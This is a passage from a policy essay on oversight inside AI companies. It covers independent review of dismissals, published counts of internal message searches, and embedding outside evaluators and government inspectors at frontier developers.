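Courts can examine a dismissal after it happens, but Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove that the OpenAI safety executive dismissed in January 2026 suffered retaliation. Someone who reviews a proposed dismissal can ask for evidence while the employee still has a job.

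The reviewer might be a board committee or an outside ombudsman, and would be independent and able to delay the decision. The reviewer would see the evidence, hear the employee and ask how the company had treated others who did the same thing. A dismissed employee usually cannot make that comparison because they cannot get access to other people's cases.

In the Institute's ratings, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each scored 10 for an "ombudsperson channel", but that criterion only requires an outside firm to run the reporting line. Such a firm passes on complaints and cannot stop a dismissal, so the high scores can mislead. Four of the five companies scored 0 for an appeal against the outcome of an investigation, and Google DeepMind scored 5.

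A board committee's independence depends on the independence of the people who choose its members. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. At Anthropic, a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company can choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement. An outside ombudsman with a fixed term and a budget the chief executive cannot cut would be harder to influence.

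Leaders could also avoid the review by moving a researcher to another project or letting her access expire, so the rule should cover transfers and loss of access that follow a leak investigation or a safety complaint.

Reviewing a dismissal first causes little delay in protecting the company if it can suspend a suspect on full pay and cut off their access the same day. Suspension would alert a spy to the suspicion, but so would dismissal. If the FBI wants a suspect left in place and unaware, the company would not be dismissing anyone yet, so there would be no dismissal to review.

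### Reporting how many searches take place

All five companies scored 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for keeping a full audit trail and for outside certification. Publishing such figures is not unusual elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that are open about internal reporting, which can include publishing annual statistics.

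A useful report on searches would count those that executives requested, those that approvers refused and those that began as emergencies. It would also give the number of people whose messages investigators read and how many of them later lost their jobs or access. Without the number of people, a company could read the messages of 5,000 employees and report only one search.

These figures would fit in the confidential annex on insider threats that Delaney and colleagues have proposed for regulators. California and New York already expect large developers to report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so developers could submit the figures with those reports.

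Reporting doesn't slow an investigation. A published count that rose from zero to one might alert a spy, but delaying publication by six months would remove most of that risk. The main weakness is that the company produces the count itself. A chief executive who hides a search from colleagues, as Staley did, will also leave it out of the report unless the regulator can compare the total with the auditor's copy of the search log.

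### Evaluators and officials inside the company

The checks described so far depend on people the company chooses or pays. Outside evaluators who work inside the company give information a second way out, because they can discover a problem without an employee having to contact a stranger.

The idea gained support in 2026. Altman said in September that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord with four commitments, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that a company can break them without legal consequences. Anthropic said the same month that it would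 let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, Nolan reported.

How much evaluators raise the chance that someone reports a secret depends on what they can see. In the earlier example of five people who know a secret, there is a 33% chance that all of them stay silent. If two evaluators also learn it, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance of silence falls to 8%. If there is only a 20% chance that the evaluators discover the secret, the chance of silence falls to 28%.

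Giving evaluators the same access as an ordinary employee may not be enough, because an ordinary employee cannot see a project that five leaders keep to themselves. Evaluators would at least need to see the full list of restricted projects and who has access to each.

Evaluators must also be free to report what they find. OpenAI told the Institute that results from pre-release testing fall under a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own reports on a model. METR has written that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions in one case, so the arrangement doesn't necessarily distort the results. But an evaluator who found evidence of a secret loyalty would need a clear right to take it to a regulator without the company's permission.

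Company leaders can choose a friendly evaluator, keep the visit short or decline to renew the contract. Nolan reports that critics thought OpenAI gave METR too little time and access to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Leaders can also remove employees whom the evaluators rely on. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers dismissed in 2026, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

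The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, and an AI regulator could do the same at the largest developers. A chief executive could not dismiss these inspectors. Employees could speak to them at work, and the law already protects many reports to the government. But a government can recall its inspectors or tell them to ignore misconduct, and would have reason to if its own leaders were part of the plot. Trump's dismissal of about 17 inspectors general in 2025 shows how quickly official watchdogs can lose their posts. Employees' warnings would be harder to suppress at a company that hosted both government inspectors and independent evaluators than at one that hosted only one of these groups.

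A foreign intelligence service could recruit anyone with access to secrets. A company can vet outside evaluators as it vets its staff, but if it also monitors them, a record of their questions would show its leaders what the evaluators suspect. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it does not log what outside evaluators type or what its models answer during pre-release testing. OpenAI offers something similar on request when technically possible. Not keeping logs protects honest evaluators but makes a dishonest one harder to catch. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only if there were evidence of spying.
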